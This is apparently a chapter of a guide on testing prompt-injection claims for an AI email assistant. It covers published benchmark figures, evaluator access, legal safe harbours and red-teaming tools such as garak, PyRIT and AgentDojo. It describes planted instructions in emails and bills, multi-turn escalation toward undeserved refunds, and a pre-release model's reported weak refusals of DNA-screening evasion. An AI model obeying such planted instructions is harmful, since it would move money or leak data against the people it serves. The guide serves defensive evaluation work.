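Anthropic states in the July system card that an attacker's chance of succeeding against Opus 5 within 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The figure comes from a prompt-injection benchmark run by Gray Swan. The card covers the six parts unevenly.

| Part | What Anthropic states | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| System | Opus 5 with extended thinking and no added safeguards | The prompts and other software around the model |
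| Attacker | 1,130 attacks from a public competition, selected because they worked on several models | How the same contestants would do if they could study Opus 5 |
| Success | An irreversible harmful act, such as leaking private data or moving money | Who or what judged it, and how often lesser failures occurred |
| Denominator | 28 scenarios in coding, computer use and tool use | How much each scenario counts, and which ones failed |
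| Tries | 1, 10 and 15 | How Gray Swan chose the attacks for each set of tries |
| Rate | 0.2% for one try, 2.0% for 15 | The margin of error |

This is far more than most buyers get, and someone with the same attacks could contradict it. Anthropic also compares Opus 5 with other companies' models, the best of which, Meta's Muse Spark, scored 16.5%. It tested its own models without added safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include safeguards. That difference would favour the rivals, so it can't explain Anthropic's lead. Anthropic helped to build the benchmark, but so did its competitors. The paper describing the competition behind it (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, as well as from British and American government bodies.

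By September the figure for Opus 5 had risen from 2.0% to 4.8%. Gray Swan's benchmark now had 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and the tested system passed some requests to the older model. Anthropic found that this made little difference to its other models' results on this benchmark, so the new attacks and scenarios probably explain most of the rise. Both figures can be correct, and a buyer who quotes either one needs to say which list of attacks it refers to.

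News reports can turn a carefully limited figure into a broad claim. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* rests on an attack success rate of 0% across 129 scenarios. Anthropic got that result in its product Claude Cowork, with ten attempts per scenario and a protection called auto mode switched on. With no safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios. Cowork still runs some safeguards when auto mode is off, but Anthropic did not include that configuration in the test, so customers who use it have no figure for it.

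### The 99% claim, rewritten

With all six parts filled in, the mail-order vendor's claim might read:

> An outsider who attacks version 4.2 of the assistant will obtain an undeserved refund or another customer's address in at most 1% of 200 agreed scenarios (100 for each goal). The assistant has its default filters on and can give refunds of up to £50 without approval. The outsider can only send emails and read the replies, has one week and £200 to spend on the whole test, and can send up to 20 emails per scenario.

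The numbers here are invented, but in a real statement each should come from the vendor or from the firm's own circumstances. The attacker's budget is £200, for example, because someone seeking £50 refunds is unlikely to spend much more.

A tester could contradict this sentence, which allows two broken scenarios out of 200. If the assistant actually fails on 1% of single emails, and the tries are independent, 20 emails per scenario would break about 18% of the scenarios, or 36. Even a fairly rough test could distinguish 2 from 36, though how far above 2 the count must be to refute the claim depends on the sample size.

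The vendor may object that its 99% figure covered only single emails from a public list. The firm can then write down that claim instead, which is easier to confirm but much less useful to a company that expects fraudsters to write their own emails. If the vendor won't answer, the tester can fill in the missing parts and label them as assumptions. A bad result then counts against the tester's version of the claim, and the vendor can dispute it only by saying which part it would change.

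## Getting access and permission to test

The mail-order firm's rewritten claim assumes an attacker who can only send emails and read the replies. A tester can do the same with an ordinary email account, but a week of testing may miss weaknesses that a patient fraudster would find in six months. Without permission, even a few hundred hostile emails could get the firm's account suspended or prompt a letter from the vendor's lawyers.

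### What each level of access allows

Evaluators can have access at roughly six levels, and many have a mixture of them.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What this can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Attack it as a customer or outsider would | That a particular attack works on the product people use |
| API (a connection through which software sends requests directly) | Send thousands of attacks automatically, at recorded settings | A success rate for a stated set of attacks |
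| API with output probabilities | See how likely the model was to give replies it didn't give | How close a failed attack came to working |
| System without guardrails | Test the model and its filters separately | Which part stops the attacks, and what remains if a filter fails |
| Model internals | Calculate attacks from the model's own numbers, or retrain it | How well the model resists attacks stronger than most outsiders could build |
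| Company documents | Read training records, internal test results and design decisions | Whether the developer ran the tests it describes and reported them fairly |

Testing through an API is convenient, but the API often gives access to a different system from the one the tester needs to evaluate. If the tester attacks the mail-order assistant's underlying language model through the model developer's API, the test leaves out the vendor's filters and refund tool, so the result isn't the attack success rate for the product the firm bought.

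Access to output probabilities saves testers a great deal of work. A language model gives each possible next token a probability and then picks one, usually with some randomness. Suppose a planted email has one chance in 1,000 of making the assistant begin its reply with "Refund approved". A tester who sees only the replies could send that email 1,000 times and still have a 37% chance of never seeing those words. With the probabilities, the tester can calculate how likely the words are without waiting for them to appear, then change the email and check whether they become more likely. Developers have a reason to hide the probabilities, since Carlini and colleagues used this kind of access in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) to extract the whole final layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20.

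Access to a model without its safeguards can reveal weaknesses that the safeguards hide. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test that asked the model for help evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. The model refused every request with all the production safeguards on, but an early version refused only 2.1% with the biological filters off. Previous models had refused every request without the filters. Someone testing only the finished product would have seen a 100% refusal rate and credited the model rather than its safeguards. The difference matters because attackers sometimes get past filters, and a developer may switch them off for trusted customers. After SecureBio reported the result, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request even with the filters off.

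SecureBio also tests "railfree" versions, which lack both the filters and the model's own biological safeguards. These tests show what a model is capable of, but little about the product on sale.

An evaluator with access to a model's internals can calculate how each small change to an input would push the model towards a given reply, so the attacking software doesn't have to guess. The evaluator can also retrain the model on a few harmful examples to see whether an ability the developer tried to remove comes back. Anyone can do this with a model whose developer has published the weights, but testing most commercial models this way requires the developer's cooperation.

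### Is black-box testing enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a black-box evaluator can show that a model has failures but almost never that it has none. A model accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all, so the evaluator has to guess which ones matter. A developer who learns what the evaluator is likely to try can also train the model to behave well on those inputs without fixing the underlying fault.

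Casper and colleagues point out that many black-box attacks begin as white-box attacks, which an attacker builds using an open model's internals and then tries on a closed model. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way. White-box methods also find different failures, such as those triggered by strings of apparent gibberish that a person typing prompts would be very unlikely to find. Casper and colleagues also want evaluators to have documents, including training data and internal test results, partly so that evaluators don't repeat the developer's work.

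Some of this evidence is stronger for image classifiers than for chatbots. An attacker can change pixels by tiny amounts but not words, which makes attacks on language models harder to calculate. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box methods are competitive against language models, and that prompts written by people or with their guidance are among the most effective. Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, an evaluator that would benefit from deeper access, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

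*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, published later in 2024, treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because it yields concrete evidence of how the actual system behaves. The same tests work whatever is inside the system, and there is less risk of leaks than with deeper access. The two papers are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. They differ mainly in where they place the burden of proof. Casper and colleagues think any audit that aims at a high level of scrutiny needs more than black-box access, while the later paper treats that need as depending on context.

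For the mail-order firm, whether email access is enough depends on the test's result. If the tester gets an undeserved refund by email, that is evidence against the claim, and nobody needs the model's weights to confirm it. If a week of emails gets nothing, that is much weaker evidence for the claim. Deeper access partly makes up for the short test, because an assistant that withstands attacks calculated from its internals will probably withstand a good deal of patient guessing.

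Developers worry that auditors will leak their models or trade secrets. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated. To reduce the risk of leaks, they suggest that evaluators could run any procedure they like on the developer's own computers without being able to copy the weights, or write their tests on a mock model and submit them to run on the real one. Evaluators could also work on the developer's premises, much as more than 300 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites. Building interfaces that are both secure and flexible enough for these tests was still an open research problem in 2024.

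Since access varies so much, readers need to know how much the evaluator had. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard summary for evaluation reports that includes the level of access and the time, money and computing available. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, defines four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the largest developers. It describes level 1 as the peak of current practice and recommends it as a baseline. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Level 2, the near-term goal for the most advanced companies, requires more non-public information, less trust in the company's statements and an assessment of risks across the whole company. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an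 audit at level 3 or 4.

These levels rate how much confidence an audit can provide, so a safe company could have a level 1 audit. A buyer who sees "independently audited" on a sales sheet should therefore ask for the audit's level as well as its result.

### What can happen to a tester who doesn't ask

Most evaluators never get access to a developer's internals. They open an account, which requires them to accept the terms of service. OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid users to bypass its protective measures, as a jailbreak does. A tester who violates such terms breaches a contract, regardless of motive.

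The usual penalty is a suspended account. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen while he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus were testing whether its image generator would reproduce frames from films. Southen opened new accounts to continue, and the company banned those too. A suspension is easy for the developer to impose and can end a study halfway through. If a firm is testing an assistant it relies on, a suspension could also interrupt its daily work, such as answering mail.

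Computer-misuse law is a more alarming threat but probably a less likely one. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people who are allowed to obtain information don't exceed their access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. The Department of Justice told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge good-faith security research. But that policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it is unclear whether getting a chatbot to write something offensive counts as security research. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 had no defence for good-faith researchers when it came into force.

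US copyright law also forbids people to break digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. Researchers asked for an exemption to test AI systems for bias and other harms. The US Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, largely because it thought the obstacles came from companies' control over accounts and terms of service, not from the law on digital locks. That control is the problem researchers meet most often.

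A licence may allow testing but forbid anyone to publish the results. Database companies have used such terms since the 1980s, after the computer scientist David DeWitt published measurements that displeased Oracle, and lawyers call them DeWitt clauses. A broad confidentiality clause can have the same effect without mentioning tests. Under either kind of clause, a mail-order firm that discovered its AI assistant gives refunds it shouldn't could have no right to warn other businesses.

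### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise not to penalise people who follow certain rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI developers for two: a legal one, not to sue researchers who test in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly, and a technical one, not to suspend their accounts. A developer that chose its own researchers could favour friendly ones, so they suggested that independent bodies such as universities vet applicants. They also suggested that suspended researchers should be able to appeal.

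Under the proposal, protection depends on conduct, so somebody who used a flaw for profit or exposed other people's data would lose it. This partly answers the objection that criminals would claim to be researchers too. But a developer can't always tell criminals from researchers during an attack, so the technical promise is harder to keep than the legal one.

Software security has had such protections for years. Many speakers at an October 2024 workshop agreed that AI evaluators need them too, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024). Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton organised the workshop with the non-profit Humane Intelligence.

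Adoption since then has been piecemeal. After seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI widened its promise to security researchers to cover some research on model safety, though the Longpre group found the scope ambiguous. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any company can adopt. A company that adopts it treats good-faith testing as authorised, agrees not to sue and waives terms of service that would forbid the work. These commitments cover only systems the company owns or controls, so the vendor of the mail-order assistant could sign up without binding the underlying model's developer.

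That same month, *Frontier AI Auditing* still called on policymakers and developers to create safe harbours for auditors who follow good practice. Lawmakers have paid more attention to who is qualified to test. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California's governor signed a law creating a registry of evaluators and asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether the most powerful developers should have to admit embedded evaluators. Being on a registry may help evaluators get invited to test, but those who test without an invitation need a different kind of protection.

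### AEF-1 and the four-day test

Invited evaluators need to agree terms with the developer. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, wrote AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*) to set minimum requirements for those terms. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, describes how it applies the standard under five headings: access and resources, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods and results, and protection of sensitive information.

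SecureBio asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one going on sale, and another without filters or safety training. It tells readers which versions it had access to and for how long, and says if that access was inadequate. It may accept money to cover its costs, but never on terms that depend on the result. Under a rule similar to Apollo's, a developer sees the report before publication and can have confidential business information removed, but not unfavourable results.

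SecureBio's four-day test of GPT-6 Astra, which NPR reported, shows how much control a developer still has over testers' access. OpenAI had agreed to five days, and 20 business days are often necessary. AEF-1 gave SecureBio no way to get either, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. The standard did give readers a way to find out about the shortfall, which most system cards don't.

Earlier tests were also short. For GPT-5.5, SecureBio had access from 2 to 9 April 2026, or six weekdays. This is partly excusable, because developers keep changing a model until shortly before release, and an early test may cover a version that nobody will use. But developers often know well in advance that they will want outside help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August, weeks before Astra's release, that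 it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate the model's hacking abilities.

SecureBio had longer with GPT-6.2 Astra. It got access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release. SecureBio therefore had 15 weekdays, still short of 20. The preliminary findings took only five days and were enough for OpenAI to act on the missing refusals. The extra two weeks let SecureBio test the repair.

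Experts at the UK's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak in GPT-5.5, which OpenAI said it had fixed. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the Institute could not properly test the final configuration, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. If an evaluator can negotiate just one extra week, it is probably best used for a second round of testing on the finished version.

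Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs at the developer, past consulting and pending job offers, so an evaluator could be negotiating a salary with the company while writing the report on its model. He adds that donors to an evaluator can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that the standard cannot remove the pressure to stay on good terms with developers, a pressure METR also disclosed. The employment and donor gaps, at least, look fixable with stricter disclosure.

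### What to ask for before signing

A mail-order firm can't demand railfree models or 20 business days with a laboratory's staff. Its one advantage over SecureBio is that the vendor wants its money. That advantage is greatest before the firm signs, so any right to test belongs in the contract. ForHumanity (2026), a non-profit that writes audit criteria, advises buyers to understand the acceptable-use terms and warns that AI systems can change in real time. A buyer can address both points in the contract.

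The firm should first get the vendor's permission to test. The vendor should name the people who may attack the assistant, the dates, the kinds of attack and any limit on volume, and confirm that it regards the work as authorised and won't suspend the account over it. The developer of the underlying model may mistake several hundred hostile emails for abuse by the vendor, and if it suspends the vendor, all the vendor's customers could be cut off at once. The firm should ask the vendor to confirm in writing that the model developer's terms allow the test, or to get the developer's permission for it. A vendor who hesitates over this may have a good reason.

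A fixed version means that the vendor records the model, filters and settings and keeps them the same from the first email to the last. The vendor probably can't promise to freeze the product for a year, because the model developer may retire the model and security fixes can't wait. Two or three weeks is a more reasonable request.

After that the firm needs notice of changes, since *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Sensible terms would be thirty days' notice of a new model, prompt notice of an emergency fix, and a right to repeat the test each time. The terms need to define "change" to include changes to the underlying model, the filters and the tools. Otherwise the vendor could replace the model without giving notice and truthfully say that the assistant's version hasn't changed.

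A staging copy is a separate installation for testing, with invented customers and refunds that move no money. It protects the firm's real customers if an attack works, and the vendor's other customers if the effects spread beyond the firm. The copy needs to have the same model, filters and permissions as the live product. It also needs to be cut off from real systems, and not all test environments have been in 2026. If the vendor has no staging copy, the firm could agree with it on a few harmless tests of the live assistant, such as planting a request to add a particular phrase to a reply.

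The last clause covers what the firm may do with the results. A right to publish is the strongest version, but a vendor may reasonably want time to fix a flaw before anyone describes it publicly. A narrower right to share the results in confidence with the firm's insurer, advisers, regulators and the vendor's other customers would meet most of the firm's needs. SecureBio's rule on removals also works here, so the vendor may remove trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, but not the success rate.

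A large vendor may refuse to change its standard contract for a customer paying £50 a month. The firm can still email the vendor for permission to test, and keep the reply. It can also ask how the vendor's own testers, or anyone else, checked the 99% figure, and on what terms. If the vendor advertises that figure but forbids every customer to test it, the firm should give it very little weight when comparing products.

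## Choosing testing tools

Once the vendor has agreed to a test, the mail-order firm's tester needs a way to send attacks and record what happens. Free software can do much of this, but each tool is built to attack a particular kind of system. The tester should therefore first consider what inputs the product accepts and what it can do, and only then how popular or easy to install a tool is.

### Tools for classifiers

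The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which IBM released in 2018, is a Python library of attacks on machine-learning models and defences against those attacks. To test an image classifier, the tester puts it in a standard wrapper that lets any attack in the library query it, then supplies correctly labelled photographs, an attack, and a limit on how much the attack may change each pixel.

A typical attack calculates the gradient, which measures how a slight change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. It then nudges every pixel in the direction that increases the error, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. The score, called robust accuracy, is the share of photographs that the classifier still labels correctly. If it labelled 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly before the attack and 430 afterwards, its accuracy fell from 90% to 43%.

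Calculating the gradient requires access to the model's internals. ART also has attacks that use only the model's outputs, though they usually need far more queries. Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026) note in *AVISE* that ART handles audio, video, text and tables as well as images. They also warn that ART takes expertise to configure and has a limited focus on weaknesses in natural language.

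A developer who wants a good score can choose a weak attack from such a library, or stop a strong one early. AutoAttack removes most of that choice by running four attacks with preset settings. Two follow the gradient using different measures of error, one searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier, and one ignores the gradient and tries random square patches. AutoAttack counts the classifier as robust on a photograph only if all four attacks fail. If the best single attack fools the classifier on 32% of photographs, the combined success rate is at least 32%, and usually higher because the other attacks succeed on some photographs where the best one fails.

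*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that when AutoAttack's creators re-tested more than 50 defended models, they got a lower robust accuracy than previously published in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. RobustBench is a public ranking based on AutoAttack. Every model on a given list is tested on the same images, with the same limit and attacks, and outsiders can download the models and rerun the test. Ten models that Talluri took from one list had robust accuracies between 43% and 71%. A high rank means only that a model withstood four known attacks, and Talluri cites a newer attack that did better than AutoAttack against 16 of 20 defended models.

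### The same attack in two libraries

Testers also have to consider how well a library implements an attack. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on up to nine image classifiers. They took the code from six public libraries, including ART, and from the attacks' inventors where available. They limited each implementation to 2,000 passes through the model per image, so that none could outperform the others simply by computing for longer.

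To score the attacks, they first found the smallest change to each image with which any implementation had fooled the classifier. Together these smallest changes represent the best known attack. They then plotted the classifier's accuracy against the size of the permitted change, once for each implementation and once for the best known attack. If *A* is the area under an implementation's curve, *A\** the area under the best curve, and *B* the area there would be if no attack ever worked, then

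optimality = (*B* − *A*) / (*B* − *A\**).

An implementation that always finds the smallest known change scores 100%, and one that never succeeds scores 0%.

The APGD attack scored 90.9% with its inventors' code and 26% with ART's, on the same small-image classifiers and with the same kind of change. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to the default number of random starting points. ART's version used five and the original used one, so ART's used up its passes before it could look for smaller changes. It still fooled the classifiers on almost 99% of images when the size of the change was unlimited. But a robustness claim normally limits that size, and a tester who used ART's version within such a limit could overestimate the classifier's robustness.

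The gap depends on the set-up. In the most common kind of test, which limits the largest change to any one pixel, ART's version scored 77.5% and the original scored 97.5%. The extra starting points would matter less to a tester with no cap on passes, and a tester who knows about the setting can change it. The inventors' code isn't always best. In one test on larger photographs, it scored 36.2% while another library's version of the same attack scored 95.9%, apparently because the two measured error differently.

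The researchers also found five programming errors, some of which made attacks crash. A tester will notice a crash, but a weak implementation of an attack overstates the model's robustness in a report that looks normal. In a later summary, *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn against relying on off-the-shelf attacks without checking them first. Running the same attack from two libraries is an easy check, and if the results differ much, the tester should find out why before reporting either.

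### Auto-ART

Auto-ART is Talluri's attempt to automate more of this work. It addresses gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient useless for guiding attacks without making the model much harder to fool. Gradient attacks then fail, and the model looks robust. Before running the main attacks, Auto-ART checks for signs of masking and, if it finds any, changes which attacks it uses.

It also estimates robustness without attacking the model. The software measures how far apart the classifier places different categories in its internal representation (*d*₁) and how widely it scatters images of the same category (*d*₂), then calculates (*d*₁ − *d*₂) / *d*₁. If the categories are 10 units apart on average and each spreads over 3, the score is 0.7. An attacker should have to push an image further when the categories are compact and far apart. On the ten RobustBench models, this method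 took about 12 seconds of computing per model, compared to 360 for AutoAttack. The two methods disagreed on the order of only three of the 45 pairs of models, and the models in each of those pairs were within about half a percentage point of each other.

Auto-ART also tests several kinds of change and reports the worst result. Developers had trained the ten models mainly to resist a small change to every pixel. Robust accuracy was 12.3 points lower when Talluri averaged over several kinds of change, and 23.5 points lower for the worst kind. (Talluri's abstract gives 23.5 points as the gap between the average and the worst result, but that gap is 11.2 points in the detailed results.) A buyer of an image classifier should therefore ask which kind of change a robustness figure covers.

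The evidence for Auto-ART is thin given how much the tool is meant to cover. Talluri lists attacks on language models and agents among its features, but all the experiments used classifiers of tiny images. The masking check caught 11 of 12 set-ups known to have the fault, but Talluri had chosen its threshold to reach that rate on the same 12. Somebody else needs to try the tool on models it wasn't tuned for. Until then, it is better for deciding which classifiers to examine first than for concluding that any of them are robust.

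### Tools for language models

garak is a scanner, which means that it runs a large collection of ready-made attacks and reports which ones appear to work. The tester tells it how to connect to the target. A part called a probe then supplies attacks of one type, garak sends them, and a detector examines each reply for signs of success. The report gives a failure rate for each probe. Cankurt, in *Garak*, a review updated in May 2026, counts more than 50 modules of probes and 28 types of detector.

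For example, a probe might include a document containing a hidden instruction to add the words "purple teapot" to a summary, and the detector would search the reply for those words. This works well for an exact phrase, but less well when success is a matter of judgement, such as whether a reply contains useful advice on fraud.

Microsoft (2024) released PyRIT to help security staff and engineers find risks in generative AI. It leaves more of the design to the tester, who specifies a target and a goal, then chooses an attack strategy. The strategy determines what PyRIT sends and when it stops. Converters change the form of a message, for example by translating or encoding it, to test whether a filter still recognises the content. A scorer rates the reply as yes or no, on a scale from 1 to 5, or as a number between 0 and 1.

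PyRIT can also run an attack over several messages. One language model writes a message to move the target towards the goal, the target replies, and another model assesses whether the goal has been reached and whether to continue. Against the mail-order assistant, the attacking model might begin with an innocent question about returns and work up to a refund over six messages. Microsoft says PyRIT "is not a replacement for manual red teaming", as SecurityWeek reports, and describes it as a way to automate the tedious parts and show experts where to look.

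### How far to trust a scanner's score

In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024), Brokman, Hofman and colleagues at Fujitsu compared garak and PyRIT with Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval. Giskard, from a company of the same name, writes attacks to fit a description of the product. CyberSecEval concentrates on whether models write insecure or malicious code. The researchers ran about 5,000 prompts against four language models and let each scanner judge its own attacks. They then labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand to see how often the scanners had misjudged them.

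These are their results for jailbreaks against one model, GPT-4o:

| Scanner | Prompts | Success rate the scanner reported | Margin of error of its judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 55% | 16.8% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 48.6% | 14.3% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 9% | 8.9% |
| Giskard | 90 | 7.8% | 3.1% |

A vendor could honestly report a jailbreak success rate above 50% or below 10%, depending on which scanner it chose from this table. The four tools use different attacks with different goals, and the researchers had to group about 35 attack types into five broad categories to compare them at all, so the results don't show that garak's attacks are seven times as good as Giskard's.

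The judges' mistakes are a bigger worry. In the worst case, garak's detectors were wrong 37% of the time when identifying successful attacks. One garak detector counted an attack as successful only if the reply contained a made-up character's name followed by a colon. The model played the character as asked but left out the colon, so the detector recorded that it had resisted. A Giskard check treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal when the model had said it was willing to produce unethical content. Using a language model as the judge didn't solve the problem. One such judge identified harmful information in a reply but passed it because another part was a refusal.

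Brokman and colleagues rate PyRIT's judge as the most reliable on average, but that ranking is a little shaky because they tested PyRIT's conversations with only 20 prompts, and the margin of error reached 22.7% for one model. All the numbers also describe software from 2024. The version of garak they used belongs to a series that began on 29 July of that year, according to piwheels' release list, *garak*, and both garak and PyRIT have changed a great deal since. The 37% figure shouldn't be quoted as garak's error rate today, but the problem may remain, since any detector that looks for particular words can miss an answer phrased differently. A tester should read some of the replies that the scanner marked as safe as well as those it marked as failures.

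### AVISE

AVISE, from the University of Oulu in Finland, is a framework for building security tests, and its first test illustrates how much a tool's design affects the result. Lempinen and colleagues took 25 scripted conversations from an earlier study. In each, the user claims to worry that somebody else is planning a crime, and gradually asks for details that would help to commit it. They tried the scripts on nine open models in two ways. In one, the software sent the scripted messages whatever the model replied. In the other, a small language model rewrote each message after the first to fit the tested model's last reply.

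When the researchers read the conversations themselves, they found harmful answers in 19 of the 225 that used fixed scripts and in 108 of the 225 that used rewritten ones. The fixed scripts often failed because the conversation had drifted and the next scripted message no longer made sense. A firm that ran only the fixed scripts would have judged the models much safer than they were.

The test also uses a small language model as its judge. The judge agreed with the researchers on 92% of the conversations with rewritten messages, but on only 79% of those with fixed scripts. It reported 60 successful attacks with the fixed scripts, of which 44 were false alarms. The researchers had written its instructions for the rewritten conversations, and it handled off-topic replies poorly. A judge that is accurate on one kind of attack may therefore be inaccurate on another, even when the target models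 are the same.

Unlike many tools, AVISE reports a confidence interval with each score. The intervals are wide because 25 conversations are too few to measure a failure rate precisely. The judge recorded two failures for the model Qwen 3.5, or 8%, with an interval from 2% to 25%. The researchers counted three when they read the conversations themselves. The paper covers one family of attacks on nine open models, so it is good evidence that the method can find weaknesses but provides little evidence about commercial products. A tester could use AVISE's approach for a chat assistant, but it has no ready-made test for planted emails.

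### Tools for agents

An agent can do damage without writing anything alarming. If the mail-order assistant replies "Thank you, I'm looking into it" and sends £50 to a fraudster, a detector that reads only the reply will record that the assistant passed the test. Tools for testing agents therefore need to check what the agent did.

AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark from researchers at ETH Zurich and their colleagues, does this with simulated workplaces, including an office, a bank and a travel agency. Each has invented data and tools for the agent to use. The software gives the agent an ordinary job, such as paying a bill, and plants an attacker's instruction in something the agent will read, such as the bill itself. Afterwards, a program inspects the simulated bank to check whether the agent paid the bill and, separately, whether it sent money to the attacker, so no judge has to interpret the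 agent's words.

The benchmark has 97 ordinary jobs and 629 combinations of job and attack. Talluri reports that GPT-4o completed 69% of the jobs without attacks and 45% with them. That drop isn't an attack success rate, because an agent can be distracted from its job without doing what the attacker wanted. Measuring both job completion and attack success is valuable because an assistant that ignored every email would resist every attack sent by email but fail at jobs that require reading it.

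Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute released in 2024, is a more general framework for writing and running tests. The tester supplies a dataset of situations, a solver (the procedure the model or agent follows in each situation), and a scorer. The scorer can be a language model, a search for particular text, or a program that checks a database. Inspect can repeat each situation several times, run an agent's tools in a closed environment, and save a log of every step. A companion collection provides ready-made tests, including a version of AgentDojo. Testers who write their own tests have to think of the attacks themselves, so the phrase "tested with Inspect" on a sales sheet gives almost no indication of how hard the test was.

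Newer tools test agents through long conversations. *ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes open software that pressures agents over several turns, using tactics such as false authority and invented policies. Several model judges with different instructions then score the whole conversation. Customer support is one of the four areas it covers, so it could help test what dishonest customers might talk the assistant into. But Bousetouane works for the company behind it, and an outside comparison like the one of the 2024 scanners would make its results easier to trust.

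### Ready-made platforms

Some organisations test many systems and want one place to run the tests and keep the results. Dioptra, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lets users register models, datasets and attacks, then run experiments through a web page or from their own programs. It records the settings of each run so that others can repeat it. It grew out of work on attacks against classifiers and works best for testing them. Installing it takes technical staff, so it suits a laboratory or a regulator better than a firm with one product to check.

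Singapore's Project Moonshot, from the AI Verify Foundation, is for testing language models and products built on them. Each of its "recipes" combines a set of questions with a way of scoring the answers, and a "cookbook" groups several recipes. Users can run these through a web page, or type attacks by hand and compare how several models respond. It is probably the easiest tool for people who don't program to start with, once somebody has installed it and connected the product. But a user who runs only the supplied recipes will find only the weaknesses that the recipe writers thought of.

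### Checking that a tool is still maintained

garak and PyRIT were both in active development in 2026. AppSecSanta, a site that reviews security tools, lists version 0.14.0 of garak in February, and Cankurt's review in May describes version 0.15.0, which added attacks over several turns and a probe for agents' tools. Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess*, a consultancy's page, dates PyRIT 1.0.0 to 24 July and 1.1.0 to 4 September. The first of those releases reorganised how PyRIT stores its attack techniques, targets, converters and scorers, so instructions written for an earlier version may no longer work. For ART, Talluri mentions a feature that arrived with version 1.20.

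On the day she chooses a tool, the tester should check its project page for the date of the last release and whether anybody answers bug reports. An abandoned scanner may still run, but its attacks stay the same while developers train their models to resist them. Benchmarks such as AgentDojo are a partial exception because their tasks have to stay the same for scores to remain comparable, though developers may already have used those tasks to prepare their models. The tester should record the version and settings of both the tool and the product being tested, because a later release of the tool may include different attacks under the same name.

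### What each tool can tell a tester

In this table, a clean result means that the tool found no successful attack.

| Tool | System under test | Access needed | Skill needed | What a clean result would show | What it would not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Classifiers, mainly of images | Internals for gradient attacks, outputs for others | Machine-learning engineer | The chosen attacks failed within the set limit | That the attack code and settings were strong enough |
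| AutoAttack with RobustBench | Image classifiers | Internals | Machine-learning programmer, with little tuning | All four attacks failed on those images | Resistance to newer attacks or other kinds of change |
| garak | Language models and chat products | A connection for sending prompts | Comfort with a command line | No reply set off a detector | That the detectors missed nothing, or that an agent took no harmful action |
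| PyRIT | Language models and products the tester can connect | An API, web connection or browser | Python programmer who can design attacks | The attacks the tester assembled failed | That a more skilled attacker would fail |
| AgentDojo | A model acting as an agent in simulated workplaces | The model's API | Python programmer | Planted instructions failed in those tasks | How a vendor's own filters, tools and settings perform |
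| Inspect | Any model or agent the tester can connect | Usually an API | Python programmer | The system passed the tests somebody wrote for it | Anything those tests left out |
| Dioptra | Mainly classifiers | The model itself, or a connection to it | Technical staff to install and run it | The chosen attacks failed at recorded settings | Resistance to attacks nobody added |
| Project Moonshot | Language models and products built on them | An API | Technical help at first, then a web page | The product passed the selected recipes | Safety against planted emails, unless somebody adds a test for them |

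### Tools for the mail-order assistant

The firm's rewritten claim covers 200 scenarios with up to 20 emails in each, or up to 4,000 emails. Sending and checking that many by hand at two minutes each would take about 133 hours, so the tester needs software. It has to deliver an attack by email, wait for the assistant to act, and check what the assistant did.

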